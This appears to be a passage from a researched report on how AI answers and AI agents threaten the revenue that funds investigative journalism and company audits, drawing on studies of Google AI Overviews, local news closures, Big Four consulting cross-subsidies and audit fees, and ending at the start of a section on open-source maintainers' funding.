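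Those figures do not prove that overviews caused the difference. Google shows overviews more often for long searches and for questions, and people who ask a question may be satisfied with a short answer from any source. The Pew researchers controlled for the wording of the search and each person's habits, and the gap remained, but they could not rule out other differences between the searches. They also collected the results pages in April, after people had made the searches in March, so some users may not have seen the overviews the researchers found.

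*Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) deals with this problem through an experiment in which 1,065 Americans installed a browser extension for two weeks in January and February 2026. The extension randomly assigned some participants to see Google unchanged and others to see it without AI Overviews, with the gap closed so that the page looked normal. Over 95 percent of the participants in these two groups did not notice a change or were unsure whether there had been one. The table shows the average number of clicks to outside websites per search, excluding advertisements.

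| Type of search | Overviews removed | Overviews shown |
|---|---|---|
| Google produced an overview | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| Overview at the top of the page | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| Overview lower down | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Google produced no overview | 0.66 | 0.63 |

Overviews reduced clicks by 38 percent in the searches where they appeared, and raised the share of those searches that ended without a click to an outside site from 54 to 72 percent. The two groups behaved almost identically in searches that produced no overview, which served as a check. The number of searches per person did not change, so people did not make up for the lost clicks by searching more.

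The 38 percent applies only to searches with an overview, which made up 42 percent of the total. Across all searches, the loss was about 15 percent of clicks. In a later article for ProMarket, Agarwal and Sen put the fall in clicks on searches with an overview at 39.8 percent. They also tested Google's argument that overviews send publishers fewer but more interested visitors. Visitors who arrived from pages with overviews stayed no longer than other visitors and were as likely to leave at once. Links inside the overviews supplied only about 8 percent of all clicks.

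The participants came from a paid survey site and used Chrome on a desktop computer, so the result may not hold for phones. Two weeks is also too short to show whether people stop expecting to click. Agarwal and Sen randomly assigned a third group to Google's AI Mode, where a chatbot replaces the list of results. Those who kept using it clicked through to publishers much less, but so many dropped out or avoided it that the comparison is unreliable.

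*Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026) uses a method called difference-in-differences to compare the change in traffic to English Wikipedia with the change in other languages where Google had not yet introduced overviews. It found that overviews reduced daily traffic to English Wikipedia articles by about 15 percent. That figure covers visits from every source, not just search, so it can be smaller than the experiment's 38 percent without contradicting it.

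None of these studies gives a separate result for news sites.

### What a lost visit costs

Agarwal and Sen note that a visit is worth more to a publisher than the advertising on one page, because the visitor may subscribe. A hypothetical site might receive a million visits a month from search, earn $10 in advertising per thousand visits and gain one subscriber, at $100 a year, per 2,000 visits. Each month's search visits would bring in $10,000 from advertisers and 500 new subscribers, who would pay $50,000 over their first year. If AI overviews removed 15 percent of the visits, the site would lose $1,500 in advertising a month and 75 new subscribers, who would have paid $7,500 in their first year.

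Most of that loss consists of subscriptions that never begin. It reduces revenue slowly, because existing subscribers don't cancel when a search page changes. Executives at McClatchy, a chain of 29 daily newspapers that includes the *Miami Herald*, told staff in November 2026 that unique visitors had fallen 39 percent in a year and paid digital subscribers 17 percent (Keierleber 2026, *After gutting newsrooms, McClatchy plans to rebuild itself around AI*). Years of staff cuts could also have driven subscribers away.

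Publishers that ask AI companies' automated crawlers to stay off their sites may lose visits. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (Zhao and Berman, 2025) found that about 75 percent of leading publishers made this request from mid-2023. Weekly visits fell by about 7 percent in the six weeks after a publisher made the request, compared with publishers that had not yet made it or never did. A smaller panel that recorded only human visitors showed a similar but less certain fall. Zhao and Berman suspect that readers became less familiar with publishers whose names no longer appeared in chatbot replies.

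### Search, social media and older losses

Traffic to news sites has fallen steeply, and AI answers explain only part of the decline. Thirty of the 50 largest news sites in the United States lost at least 10 percent of their visits in the year to February 2026, and eleven grew, according to Media Confidential's *February's Top 50 U.S. News Websites Are* (2026), which used estimates from the analytics firm Similarweb. ABC News lost 64 percent, but nearly all of that came between January and February 2026. Such a sudden drop was probably caused by a change to the site's own pages or to the way Similarweb counts them.

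According to the 2026 trends report from the Reuters Institute at Oxford, visits from Google search to more than 2,500 news sites fell by 33 percent worldwide, and by 38 percent in the United States, in the year to November 2025. Over three years, visits from Facebook fell by 43 percent and visits from X by 46 percent. The figures come from Chartbeat, which measures traffic for publishers.

Search visits in the United States fell by more than twice the 15 percent that the experiment implies, even though the experiment took place later, when overviews were probably more common. Part of the difference may be that the comparison starts in November 2024, when the presidential election drew unusually many people to news sites. Google also changes its ranking system, and some people now ask a chatbot instead of searching. Overviews could also hurt news sites more than other sites, but nobody has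 shown this.

Zhao and Berman found that visits from search to large newspapers held steady from late 2022 until May 2024, while the number of people who went straight to the sites fell moderately. Both fell after Google introduced AI overviews. But Google also changed its ranking system in August 2024, too soon afterwards for the data to separate the two effects.

The losses from social media come from platforms' decisions about what to show in their feeds. Facebook chose to show its users less news, and Pulitzer Center's *The Complicated Relationship Between Journalism Funding and Tech* (2026) describes how TikTok and Instagram keep users inside their apps by giving little prominence to outside links. These decisions would have hurt publishers even without language models.

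Print had declined long before that. Daily newspaper circulation has fallen from between 50 and 60 million around 2000 to about 15 million, according to Fortune (2025). The Pulitzer Center article points out that clicks from technology platforms became vital to publishers only after they had lost so much print revenue. Publishers have now started to lose visits from search too.

### Which articles are most at risk

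Google shows AI overviews most often for the kind of search that leads people to service journalism. Pew found them more often on searches that began with a question word, were longer, or contained both a noun and a verb. Someone who types "how long does a passport renewal take" wants a fact that fits into one sentence. An article answering that question used to earn money because the reader had to open it.

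Hard news is probably less at risk, though the evidence is thin. Liz Reid, Google's head of search, wrote in May 2024 that the company aimed not to show AI overviews for hard news, where freshness and accuracy matter. The Reuters Institute reported that publishers of weather, television guides and horoscopes had lost more than publishers of general news. Agarwal and Sen have not yet separated their results by type of search. A chatbot can't summarise a scoop before somebody publishes it, which helps to explain the *Cornell Daily Sun*'s million visits. Once the story is out, the chatbot can repeat the facts as freely as any rival newspaper, and readers who look for it a week later may see only the summary.

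The loss from AI falls first on service articles, which now subsidize investigations as classified advertisements did in 2000. A smaller initial loss for hard news does not protect investigations, because hard news never paid for them.

Chatbots can summarise recipes as easily as passport rules, so part of the *New York Times* bundle is also at risk. Its games are safer. A chatbot can invent a word puzzle in seconds, but people play Wordle partly because their friends are solving the same puzzle that day.

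McClatchy is moving towards lifestyle publishing. Its new sites cover true crime, the coastal South, camping and college sport, and use AI-generated articles and sponsored content. A subsidiary that supplies their technology also sells goods such as rosemary oil and mushroom coffee. Profits from the sites could pay for local reporting, as classifieds once did, but nothing obliges the company to spend them that way. Kristine Sherred, who chairs a union of journalists in Washington State, told Keierleber that staff left the November meeting thinking that "it wasn't about news".

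### Local news in 2026

Northwestern University's Medill School of Journalism counts American news outlets every year through its Local News Initiative. In October 2026 it found 238 counties with no locally based source of news, up from 212 in the initiative's *The State of Local News 2025* (2025). The increase is the largest in at least five years. Between July 2025 and August 2026, 170 newspapers closed, or nearly three a week, according to the initiative's *Land of Lincoln, Land of Loss* (2026). About 5,400 newspapers remain, 40 percent fewer than in 2004.

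Illinois lost 30 papers, more than any other state. A 130-mile stretch of its southern counties now has almost no local reporting. The nearest regional paper, the *Southern Illinoisan*, has three news reporters for an area as large as Massachusetts and New Jersey combined. It could hardly spare one of them for six months to work on a single story.

Very little of this can yet be blamed on AI. The papers that closed were mostly small, and many were weeklies that earned their money in print and received little traffic from Google. The article on Illinois lists other causes. Industry analysts expect newspaper revenue to drop about 5 percent in 2026, chiefly because of weak print advertising and slowing growth in digital income. The price of newsprint rose nearly 18 percent in a year as American mills closed or stopped making it. Some owners retired and could not find a buyer. Zach Metzger, who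 directs the count, also mentioned many potential reasons in the Local News Initiative's podcast *Inside the 2026 State of Local News Report* (2026).

AI may matter more for larger papers, which depend more on their websites. Digital traffic to local newspapers fell 50 percent over four years, according to Medill's announcement, reprinted as Editor & Publisher's *Medill releases 2026 State of Local News Report* (2026). The previous year's count had already found a four-year fall of more than 45 percent at the 100 largest papers, according to What Works' *Digital startups are a bright spot* (2025). Much of the drop therefore happened before AI overviews became common. Individual papers have lost a lot of traffic since. PennLive, the site of the Harrisburg *Patriot-News*, had 8.2 million visits in August 2026, down 34 percent from about 12.5 million a year earlier. Culpepper presents this fall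 as typical of a period when visits from Google were dropping.

Layoffs also reached the bigger papers in 2026. McClatchy cut more than 90 journalists in September, although someone close to the decision told the *New York Times* that AI was not the reason. Revenue has held up better than traffic in at least one survey, the Local Media Consortium's *Local Media Industry Looks to Optimize Cross-Platform Ad Growth in 2026* (2026), in which 72 percent of local publishers reported that digital revenue had risen or stayed level in 2025. But the survey could not include papers that had already closed, and far more publishers named subscriptions as a leading problem than had the year before.

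New outlets replace some of the newspapers that close. Medill counted 75 start-ups in the past year, fewer than half the number of closures. The vast majority of new digital sites open in cities and suburbs, Fortune reports, but the counties that lose a paper are mostly rural.

### What AI saves

Reporters have used machine learning to search records for at least a decade. For a 2016 series on doctors who sexually abused patients, the *Atlanta Journal-Constitution* collected more than 100,000 disciplinary documents from the websites of state medical regulators. At ten minutes per document, one reporter would have needed more than eight years of full-time work to read them all. The paper's data team trained software to score how likely each document was to concern sexual misconduct, which left about 6,000 for reporters to read. The paper found more than 2,400 doctors whom regulators had disciplined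 for sexual misconduct involving patients.

Two small non-profit newsrooms in Chicago, the Invisible Institute and City Bureau, used a similar method for *Missing in Chicago*, which won a Pulitzer Prize in 2024. With volunteers' help, they trained a program to search thousands of complaints against the police for those that involved missing people. The police had not filed these complaints under a single heading. The program found 54 such complaints from 2011 to 2015, and the reporters then had to find the families.

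Language models can find relevant material without training on examples. In 2024 the *New York Times* obtained more than 400 hours of recordings of meetings held by a network of activists who disputed the results of American elections. Listening to them all would have taken one person ten working weeks. Reporters transcribed the recordings, used language models to find notable passages and checked those passages themselves. In late 2026, AI agents could also write the programs that gather documents from dozens of government websites, work that specialists did in Atlanta.

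In each of these cases, AI mostly let reporters attempt work they would otherwise have ruled out, rather than shrinking an existing budget. AI saves less on an ordinary investigation. If a third of the cost of the probation series had gone on reading and sorting records, and AI had removed nine-tenths of that work, the bill would have dropped from $216,500 to about $150,000, which is still more than advertising could plausibly cover.

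Owners also decide what to do with the savings. A newspaper whose reporters work twice as fast can publish twice as many investigations or employ half as many reporters. Zhao and Berman found that editorial jobs had risen as a share of publishers' advertised vacancies, so their data showed no sign that publishers were replacing journalists with AI. But McClatchy's chief operating officer told staff that the company's AI programme would "provide cash, frankly, to keep the business afloat".

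### What AI leaves to reporters

Much of the most valuable evidence isn't in any database. The *New York Times* had recordings to analyse because somebody passed them on. People who take that risk usually want to know who will receive the material, whether that person will protect their name and what will happen if an employer or a court tries to identify them. A reporter can promise to go to jail rather than reveal a source, and some have been jailed for refusing. If a source talks to a chatbot instead, a court can order the company that runs it to hand over the chat logs.

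Publishing an accusation also carries legal risk. Frank VanderSloot, a wealthy businessman and political donor, sued *Mother Jones* over a 2012 article. The magazine won in 2015, but its editors said the case cost the magazine and its insurer about $2.5 million, seven times the cost of the prison investigation. AI can help a lawyer check a draft, and McClatchy already uses it in legal review, but the publisher is still liable for any damages. A publisher that might have to defend an article in court still needs a person to confirm each claim with documents and put it to the accused before publication.

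An accusation also needs someone who is accountable for it. An official can dismiss a chatbot's summary as a mistake, since chatbots make mistakes and nobody in particular answers for them. Officials find it harder to dismiss a named reporter whose editors will publish the documents and keep reporting on the story. Edgerly and Franklin found that people in the Chicago area distrust news made with AI, so an investigation that visibly relied on it might persuade fewer readers. Cheap forgeries will also make checking more expensive, because reporters now have to consider whether a leaked email or recording is genuine.

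### Answers to the four questions

The share of the cost that AI puts at risk varies widely between newsrooms, and publishers do not disclose it. If a regional paper gets 40 percent of its visits from Google and loses 15 percent of those, its total visits fall by 6 percent. If every search produced an AI overview and each one had the same effect, the paper would lose about 15 percent of all its visits. Varian's figures imply that newspapers lost more than a fifth of their revenue when classifieds disappeared, so AI answers in search are so far a smaller shock. But they affect papers that have already spent two decades cutting costs, and the calculation leaves out readers who have stopped using search. The *New York Times*, which has millions of bundle subscribers, has less to lose from search than a chain that still depends on page views for revenue.

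AI can already replace much service journalism, because its readers want only an answer. It can replace recipes almost as easily, but it has less effect on games that people play together. It cannot replace the first report of something hidden, but it can repeat that report within minutes, which reduces the reward for publishing first.

Nobody has a legal duty to keep paying for investigations. National papers that sell subscriptions have a commercial reason to do so, because exclusive reporting can persuade people to choose them over a free summary. Owners of local chains have a weaker reason. McClatchy, for example, belongs to a hedge fund and carries heavy debts, and most residents who would benefit from an investigation of their county government don't subscribe. *Saving the News* predicted this division, with long investigations continuing in Silicon Valley and disappearing from city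 halls.

AI makes some investigations much cheaper, especially those that begin with a large set of records, and makes a few possible for the first time. The costs of finding sources, checking evidence and defending the result in court remain, and forgeries may raise them. A local paper with three reporters could use AI to read every contract its county signs, but one of the three would still have to call the contractors, and the paper would still need money to pay that reporter.

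## Company audits

An audit is an independent examination of a company's accounts. The auditor compares a sample of transactions with invoices and bank records, watches staff count the stock, questions managers' estimates and signs an opinion on whether the accounts are fair. American law requires companies listed on a stock exchange to buy an audit every year, and British law also requires this of most large private companies. A newspaper's owner, by contrast, can close the investigations desk at any time. Lenders, suppliers and pension savers rely on the audit opinion without paying the auditor.

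A company chooses its auditor and pays the fee, usually through a committee of its board. The Big Four firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) do most of the audit work at large companies. In 2024 they earned 98 percent of the audit fees paid by the 350 largest companies on the London Stock Exchange, according to *Audit market and competition developments* (2025) by the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates British auditors.

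The same firms sell non-audit services, such as consulting, tax advice and help with takeovers. KPMG's US firm earned $13.28 billion in its 2025 financial year, of which audit brought in nearly $4 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *KPMG to Cut 10% of US Audit Partners to Reshape Practice* (2026). Firms used to sell some of these services to companies they audited. Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for audit work in 2000 and $27 million for other services. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which bars auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to companies they audit. Britain and the EU have similar bans and cap the fees for the services they still allow. Firms can still advise companies they don't audit, so if consulting subsidises audits today, most of the money comes from those companies.

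### Consulting profits and the cost of an audit

Partners in these firms share their profits, so consulting income could pay for audit staff and technology that audit fees would not cover. Until recently, the firms themselves could not have measured any such subsidy. Claire Lindridge, who supervises the audit market for the FRC, said in the FRC's *In Conversation* (2024) that most of the Big Four had not properly priced the specialists whom auditors borrow from other departments. For example, suppose a pensions expert whose time sells for £300 an hour outside the firm spends 30 hours checking a company's pension liabilities for an audit team. If the audit budget is charged only £4,000, the consulting side has subsidised the audit by £5,000 without anyone deciding to do so.

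Technology is now the most likely place for such a subsidy. The mid-sized firm RSM is investing $1 billion over three years in firm-wide AI tools, and KPMG's Rob Fisher said in Bloomberg Law's *AI Efficiency Gains Push Accounting Firms to Reimagine Pricing* (2026) that firms often cannot attribute this spending to individual projects. Suppose a firm earns 30 from audit and 70 from other work, and spends 5 on a shared AI system. If each side pays in proportion to its revenue, audit pays 1.5. If revenue from other work then falls to 50, audit pays almost 1.9. The extra cost is a little over 1 percent of audit revenue, which would not endanger the audits.

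### Cheap audits that win other work

A subsidy could also go the other way, with firms selling audits below cost to get close to a company's directors and sell them something else. Newly hired auditors do charge low fees. *The Effects of Auditor Change on Audit Fees* (Simon and Francis, 1988) found that American companies that changed auditor got a discount of about 24 percent in the first year and about 15 percent in each of the next two.

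Linda DeAngelo's *Auditor Independence, "Low Balling", and Disclosure Regulation* (1981) had already explained first-year discounts without reference to consulting. A new auditor spends extra time learning a company's systems, and the company's staff spend time explaining them. The existing auditor can therefore charge somewhat more than the audit costs before the company would save money by switching. Firms compete for that future surplus by cutting the first year's fee.

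Suppose an audit costs 100 a year, learning the company costs a new auditor another 30 in the first year, and changing auditor costs the company 10 in staff time. If audit firms expect to keep a client for five years, competition leads to a fee of 98 in the first year and 108 in each of the next four, ignoring interest. The auditor loses 32 in the first year and earns it back at 8 a year. The company saves nothing by leaving, because a rival's first-year fee of 98 plus 10 in staff time also comes to 108.

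Regulators at the time thought the initial discount compromised auditors. DeAngelo replied that the 8 a year still to come can influence auditors, because they may lose it if they offend the client. The discount is a result of that future surplus and does no harm itself, since money already lost cannot influence an auditor.

There is little sign that accounting firms cut audit prices to win consulting work. If they did, companies that also bought consulting from their auditor should have paid less for the audit, but *Auditing, Consulting, and Auditor Independence* (Simunic, 1984) found that they paid more. One explanation is that a company in the middle of a merger needs more of both. *Evidence on the Joint Determination of Audit and Non-Audit Fees* (Whisenant, Sankaraguruswamy and Raghunandan, 2003) allowed for each fee to affect the other, and the link disappeared. *The Joint Determination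 of Audit Fees, Non-Audit Fees, and Abnormal Accruals* (Antle, Gordon and colleagues, 2006), however, found signs in British data that knowledge gained in audits helped firms to supply other services.

### How routine testing trains auditors

The most important subsidy may be within the audit itself. Trainees do the routine testing, such as checking that a recorded sale has a matching contract and payment. Suppose a firm bills clients for 1,300 hours of a trainee's time a year at £80 an hour, or £104,000, and spends £60,000 on the trainee's salary, exam courses and desk. The remaining £44,000 helps pay the managers who correct the trainee's work and adds to partners' profits. A few trainees eventually become the partners who sign audit opinions. Many others leave to run companies' finances, so audit clients have also paid to train a large part of the accounting profession outside the firms.

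Firms began weakening this arrangement before AI agents could do the work. Going Concern's *KPMG Plans to Hand Routine Testing Off to AI* quotes a 2024 comment to the US regulator from someone at an audit firm. The commenter said that the firm's staff would never see cash testing, because workers abroad did it, and that the effect would show when those staff became managers.

### EY's abandoned split

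In September 2022, EY's global leaders agreed to ask partners to approve splitting off consulting and most tax work into a separate listed company. Independence rules prevented EY from advising or forming business alliances with companies it audits, such as Amazon and Google's parent, Alphabet, so the consultants had good reason to think that audit was costing them money. Under the plan, the new company would borrow and sell shares to give audit partners cash worth several times their annual pay.

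The leaders of EY's US firm withdrew their support in April 2023, and EY dropped its plan to separate its audit and consulting businesses after reportedly spending about $600 million on it. Partners disagreed about how many tax specialists should stay with the auditors, who need them to check the tax figures in a company's accounts. Some also doubted that the audit firm would be strong enough on its own. Consultants complained that they lost business because of audit work, while some auditors feared losing the income and expertise of the rest of the firm. Both groups could have been right, since a firm can lose consulting clients because of its audits and still use consulting profits to support its audit work.

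### The FRC's ring-fence

Britain tried a milder separation. After several large companies failed in the 2010s, the Competition and Markets Authority recommended in 2019 that the Big Four run their audit practices separately, without sharing profits. The FRC (2020) then announced principles for "operational separation", under which audit practices should not rely on lasting subsidies from the rest of the firm.

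The current rule, in the FRC's *Operational Separation* (2024), bars any "material, structural cross subsidy persisting in either direction" between a firm's audit practice and the rest of the firm. The FRC checks this by comparing the profits each side earns with the profits its partners receive. It allows for one-off items and for investment to improve audit quality, so a firm could temporarily spend consulting profits on better audits without breaking the rule. If the FRC finds a lasting subsidy, the firm has to agree a plan to remove it.

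Audit practices must also earn at least 75 percent of their revenue from audit work, pay market rates for specialists from elsewhere in the firm and publish their own profit and loss accounts. They may not collect fees for introducing clients to the firm's consultants, and firms may not reward audit staff for sales by other departments.

All four firms met the 2024 deadline for operational separation, according to the FRC's *Big Four audit firms conclude transition period of operational separation* (2024). The regulator promised to publish an assessment of their compliance in the first half of 2025 and another every year. *What is Operational Separation?* (2026), by the Centre for Public Interest Audit, a British policy body, collects the experience of the firms and of the independent directors on their new audit boards. Some of those directors said that audit had become more profitable than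 the rest of the firm. That would mean consulting no longer subsidizes audit at those firms, if it ever did. But the paper relies on people involved in the separation, and its evidence of the FRC's own view dates from October 2024.

The arrangement is also voluntary. A planned bill would have given a new regulator the power to impose operational separation, and a reserve power to break up the firms, but the government dropped it in January 2026.

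The FRC wants to keep one kind of support: the financial resilience that Lindridge said an audit practice gains from belonging to a larger and more varied business. If an audit firm faces a large fine or a lawsuit over a failed company, consulting profits can absorb the loss. This protection has value even in years when no money changes hands, although it does not appear in a profit and loss account. A long decline in consulting would reduce its value.

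### Do non-audit fees make audits worse?

If selling advice harms audits, losing that income might even improve them. Much of the research uses American data from just before and after the 2002 ban, when auditors still sold a lot of consulting to their audit clients. *The Relation between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management* (Frankel, Johnson and Nelson, 2002) found that companies paying relatively more for non-audit services were more likely to just meet or beat analysts' profit forecasts. These companies also had larger discretionary accruals, accounting adjustments that managers can use to raise or lower reported profit. *Do Nonaudit Services Compromise Auditor Independence?* (Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew, 2003) showed that the results for accruals depended on how researchers adjusted for company performance.

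DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002), in *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, found that auditors who earned more from non-audit services were no less willing to warn that a struggling company might fail. Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz (2004), in *Auditor Independence, Non-Audit Services, and Restatements*, found that companies that bought more tax services from their auditor were less likely to have to correct their published accounts later, possibly because the auditor learned something useful from the tax work. Companies that bought other services from their auditor, which they did not describe in detail, were more likely to have to make such corrections.

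The evidence that advisory work seriously harms audits is weak, and the worst conflicts of interest are now illegal. If AI takes away auditors' advisory work, they probably won't become noticeably more independent, and they could lose some useful knowledge of their clients' taxes.

### What has happened to consulting revenue

Audit has recently grown faster than the rest of the business at the British Big Four. The FRC's figures for 2024 are:

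| Firm | Growth in audit income | Growth in non-audit income |
|---|---|---|
| EY | 14% | −5% |
| Deloitte | 12% | 0% |
| PwC | 10% | 1% |
| KPMG | 5% | 0% |

AI was probably a small part of the cause of the Big Four's slowdown in 2024. Non-audit income at four smaller firms, RSM, BDO, Grant Thornton and Forvis Mazars, grew by between 5 and 10 percent, although their clients had access to the same chatbots. The Big Four had also grown very quickly before the slowdown. Their total UK fee income rose 11.1 percent in 2023 and 1.2 percent in 2024, according to ICAEW, a professional body for chartered accountants.

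AI's pressure on consulting revenue has become clearer since then. The Irish Times' *Consultants head for a showdown with their own clients* (2026) reports that companies are demanding that consultants pass on savings from AI. EY's UK consulting revenue fell 6 percent in its 2025 financial year, while assurance, the division that includes audit, grew 3 percent, according to Particle.news' *EY UK Posts Modest Growth as Record Profits Lift Partner Pay*. PwC plans to standardise its consulting across countries after a fall in fees, according to City AM's *PwC consulting overhaul reveals AI reckoning for the Big Four*.

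Yet EY's takeover and strategy work in Britain grew 10 percent in the year its consulting shrank. The firms are also trying to replace lost projects with long contracts to run clients' back offices, which could supply a fifth of consulting revenue at some of them within a few years, according to Bloomberg Law's *Big Four Firms Embrace AI to Revamp Corporate Service Offerings* (2026). Consulting growth is slowing, and some firms' consulting revenue has fallen, but the business has not collapsed as classified advertising did.

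A firm under pressure may give up some audits before it gives up consulting. In April 2026 KPMG's US firm cut 400 consulting jobs and said it would stop auditing federal agencies, according to Bloomberg Law's *KPMG Cuts 400 Consulting Jobs, Phases Out Federal Auditing* (2026). KPMG said the changes would let it reinvest in growing parts of the business. The agencies still need audits but will have fewer firms to choose from.

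### Audit fees under pressure

AI could also lower the price of the audit itself. In 2025 KPMG International, the body that coordinates KPMG's national firms, told its own auditor, Grant Thornton, to pass on the savings from AI, and threatened to find another accountant. The fee fell 14 percent, from $416,000 to $357,000, according to The Irish Times' *KPMG pressed its auditor to pass on AI cost savings* (2026). KPMG International also argued for a lower fee on the grounds that its books were fairly simple and that Grant Thornton knew them well after several years.

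Audit fees have kept rising. Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission paid a record $18.7 billion for audits in the 2025 financial year, even though fewer companies reported fees than in any of the previous 19 years, according to Ideagen's *Audit fee trends 2026* (2026). In Britain, the average fee for auditing a listed company, bank or insurer rose 7 percent in 2024, after rising 27 percent in 2023.

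KPMG's clients can now make the same argument to KPMG. Sergio de la Fe, a partner at RSM, gave Bloomberg Law the example of a tax report that used to take 20 hours and might now take 10, and asked whether the firm or the client should keep the difference. A firm that bills by the hour would lose half its revenue on such a report unless it raised its rate. Many firms hope to charge for the value of the result instead. This is harder for audits, because much of their value goes to investors, who don't negotiate the fee.

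The law requires companies to buy audits but doesn't say how many hours of work an audit must contain. Suppose an audit costs an audit firm 100, of which 40 is routine testing and 60 is planning, review and judgement, and the fee is 110. If AI saves 30 on testing, the cost falls to 70, and the firm can give the client a 30 percent discount, charge 77 and still make a profit. If a rival bids 60, the firm has to lose money to match it or cut another 10, and most of the remaining work is planning, review and judgement. The client's managers can see the lower fee, but investors can't easily see that a partner spent less time questioning the accounts.

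For now this is only a risk. A 14 percent cut would leave the firm in the example with a larger profit than before. Auditing standards, inspections and the fear of lawsuits also limit how much work an auditor can leave out.

AI could also reduce the advantage that existing auditors have over competitors. If software can read ten years of contracts in a day, a new auditor needs less time to learn the company. In the earlier example, cutting the learning cost from 30 to 10 halves the existing auditor's yearly surplus, from 8 to 4, and reduces the first-year loss from 32 to 16. By DeAngelo's reasoning, an auditor who would lose less surplus if replaced has less reason to give in to the client.

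### Fewer people in the audit

KPMG has been the most explicit about what AI will replace. It planned to try out AI agents in the summer of 2026 and to rely on them fully for certain tests in 2027. One agent would direct perhaps more than 20 others through work such as checking payroll and revenue contracts. *AI Is Taking Over Audit Functions. Accounting Needs to Get Ready* (Bloomberg Law, 2026), by James O'Dowd, who runs a consultancy, quotes KPMG's audit technology chief, Thomas Mackenzie, as expecting "next to no human beings" to do routine testing within two to three years. People would still collect data, assess risks and review the agents' work. A reader of Going Concern, an accounting news site, noted that auditors also examine signatures on paper and watch processes being carried out, which an agent running on a server can't do.

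In April 2026 KPMG also decided to remove about 10 percent of its US audit partners. About 100 people are leaving, some involuntarily, according to Quartz (2026). The timing suggested that AI was a cause, and Bloomberg Law reported other reasons too. KPMG had more audit partners than its competitors, and years of early retirement offers had not persuaded enough of them to leave. The firm said it was matching the team's size and skills to its audit technology. It had also gained more listed audit clients over two years than any other Big Four firm. If the number of audits stayed the same, each remaining partner would oversee about 11 percent more of them.

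The more lasting problem is where the next partners will come from. O'Dowd argues that auditors learn judgement by seeing hundreds of small errors before they have to decide on a serious one, and that the profession cannot replace its senior members without that experience. Mackenzie has said that KPMG will no longer hire graduates to prepare audit files. Macintyre (2025) reported in *Big four cut jobs for graduates as AI adds to consulting crisis* that the Big Four had already begun to cut graduate recruitment in Britain, and attributed the cuts to offshoring and a wider crisis in consulting as well as to AI.

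Firms could teach the same skills differently. A KPMG executive told Fortune (2026) that AI simulations could reproduce experience that would have taken a professional perhaps four years to gain. KPMG also plans to offer the simulations to clients, so it has a commercial reason to praise them. Simulations could expose a trainee to more frauds in a month than most auditors see in a career. But firms won't know whether this prepares trainees to tell a powerful finance director that the figures are wrong until those trainees are senior enough to have to do it.

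AI could also make auditor training harder to fund. When trainees did the testing, they earned the firm more than it spent on them. If AI agents do the testing, training becomes a cost with no immediate income, and each firm has a reason to train too few auditors because it can hire those trained by rivals. Audit fees could still cover the cost, but only if firms keep some of the savings from AI and spend them on trainees who don't yet bring in revenue.

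### AI and the quality of audits

The best evidence on AI in audits predates chatbots. *Is Artificial Intelligence Improving the Audit Process?* (Fedyk, Hodson and colleagues, 2022) used more than 310,000 résumés to work out how many AI specialists each of the 36 largest American audit firms employed, then compared this with the firms' later results. A typical step up in AI investment (one standard deviation) went with a 5 percent fall in the likelihood that a client would have to correct its accounts, and a 0.9 percent fall in fees. Accounting staff numbers were 3.6 percent lower after three years and 7.1 percent lower after four.

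Audits seem to have improved as firms employed fewer accountants, and clients received only a small part of the savings. But well-run firms may have invested in AI earlier and also done better audits for other reasons. KPMG now intends to replace a whole category of trainee work, which the software of that period did not do.

In 2025 Britain's FRC reviewed how the six largest audit firms approved automated tools, and found that the firms were not formally measuring the tools' effect on audit quality.

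Inspections give a rough idea of what can go wrong in audits. The FRC judged that 79 percent of the 116 audits it inspected needed no more than limited improvements, the same share as the year before, according to CPIA's *Audit quality remains strong in 2026* (2026). Weaknesses recur where auditors must use judgement and challenge managers, including in valuations, provisions for future losses, revenue and inventory, according to the FRC's *Annual Review of Audit Quality 2026* (2026). The US audit regulator, the PCAOB (2026), which is funded by a levy on listed companies and brokers, found significant deficiencies in 8 of the 64 KPMG audits it reviewed in 2025, mostly in the testing of inventory and other assets.

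AI agents can test every sales record instead of a sample, which should catch more errors in routine transactions. They would help less with the weaknesses inspectors keep finding in audits. An agent can value a loss-making factory under a hundred assumptions, but the auditor still has to decide whether the managers' preferred assumption is reasonable, and refuse to sign if it isn't.

### How audit fares on the four questions

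Consulting probably covers little of the everyday cost of British Big Four audits, since the FRC forbids a lasting subsidy and some audit practices now earn more than the rest of the firm. It mainly protects the audit practice against a bad year. The income firms earn from trainees' routine testing matters more to the future of audit, but firms do not publish how much of the trainees' training it pays for.

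AI can already take over some consulting and tax work, and clients are using it to bargain over fees for the rest. It may soon do most testing of digital records, but it can't easily replace stock counts or conversations in which an auditor notices a manager avoiding a question.

Companies that need an audit have to buy one whatever happens to consulting, so the duty to pay is stronger here than for journalism. But firms have no similar duty to supply audits or train auditors. The number of registered audit firms in Britain fell 6.9 percent in 2024, when 430 gave up their registration and 172 applied to register, according to the FRC's *Key Facts and Trends in the Accountancy Profession 2025* (2025). ICAEW links the decline to uncertainty about audit reform.

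AI makes testing cheaper, and the audit as a whole somewhat cheaper, once audit firms have recovered what they spent on the technology. It also adds work, because companies are starting to use AI in their accounts and auditors have to work out how to check it. A fraudulent manager can now use AI to produce convincing invoices in minutes, so a document that matches the accounts is weaker evidence than it used to be. Auditors will therefore more often have to confirm a sale with the customer or the bank.

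## How open-source maintainers are paid

Listed companies must by law pay for an audit of their accounts, but they do not have to pay to maintain the free software they use. Much of that software is open source, meaning its licence lets anyone use, change and share the code. Programmers share it as packages, which are ready-made components for jobs such as processing dates or drawing charts, and one application can depend on hundreds of them.

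Each package has one or more maintainers, who review changes that strangers propose and fix faults that users report. Everyone who installs the package benefits from this work, but very few pay for it.

### Where the money comes from

Many maintainers work for a company that uses their package and spend part of their paid week on it. Others earn nothing from the package itself, but it makes them known and helps them get better jobs. Some sell consulting to businesses that found them through the project. Some sell a product alongside the free code, such as a hosted version or a set of extra components, and buyers often discover it while reading the package's online manual. Companies and individuals also donate, and a few governments pay for upkeep, as Germany does through its Sovereign Tech Agency.

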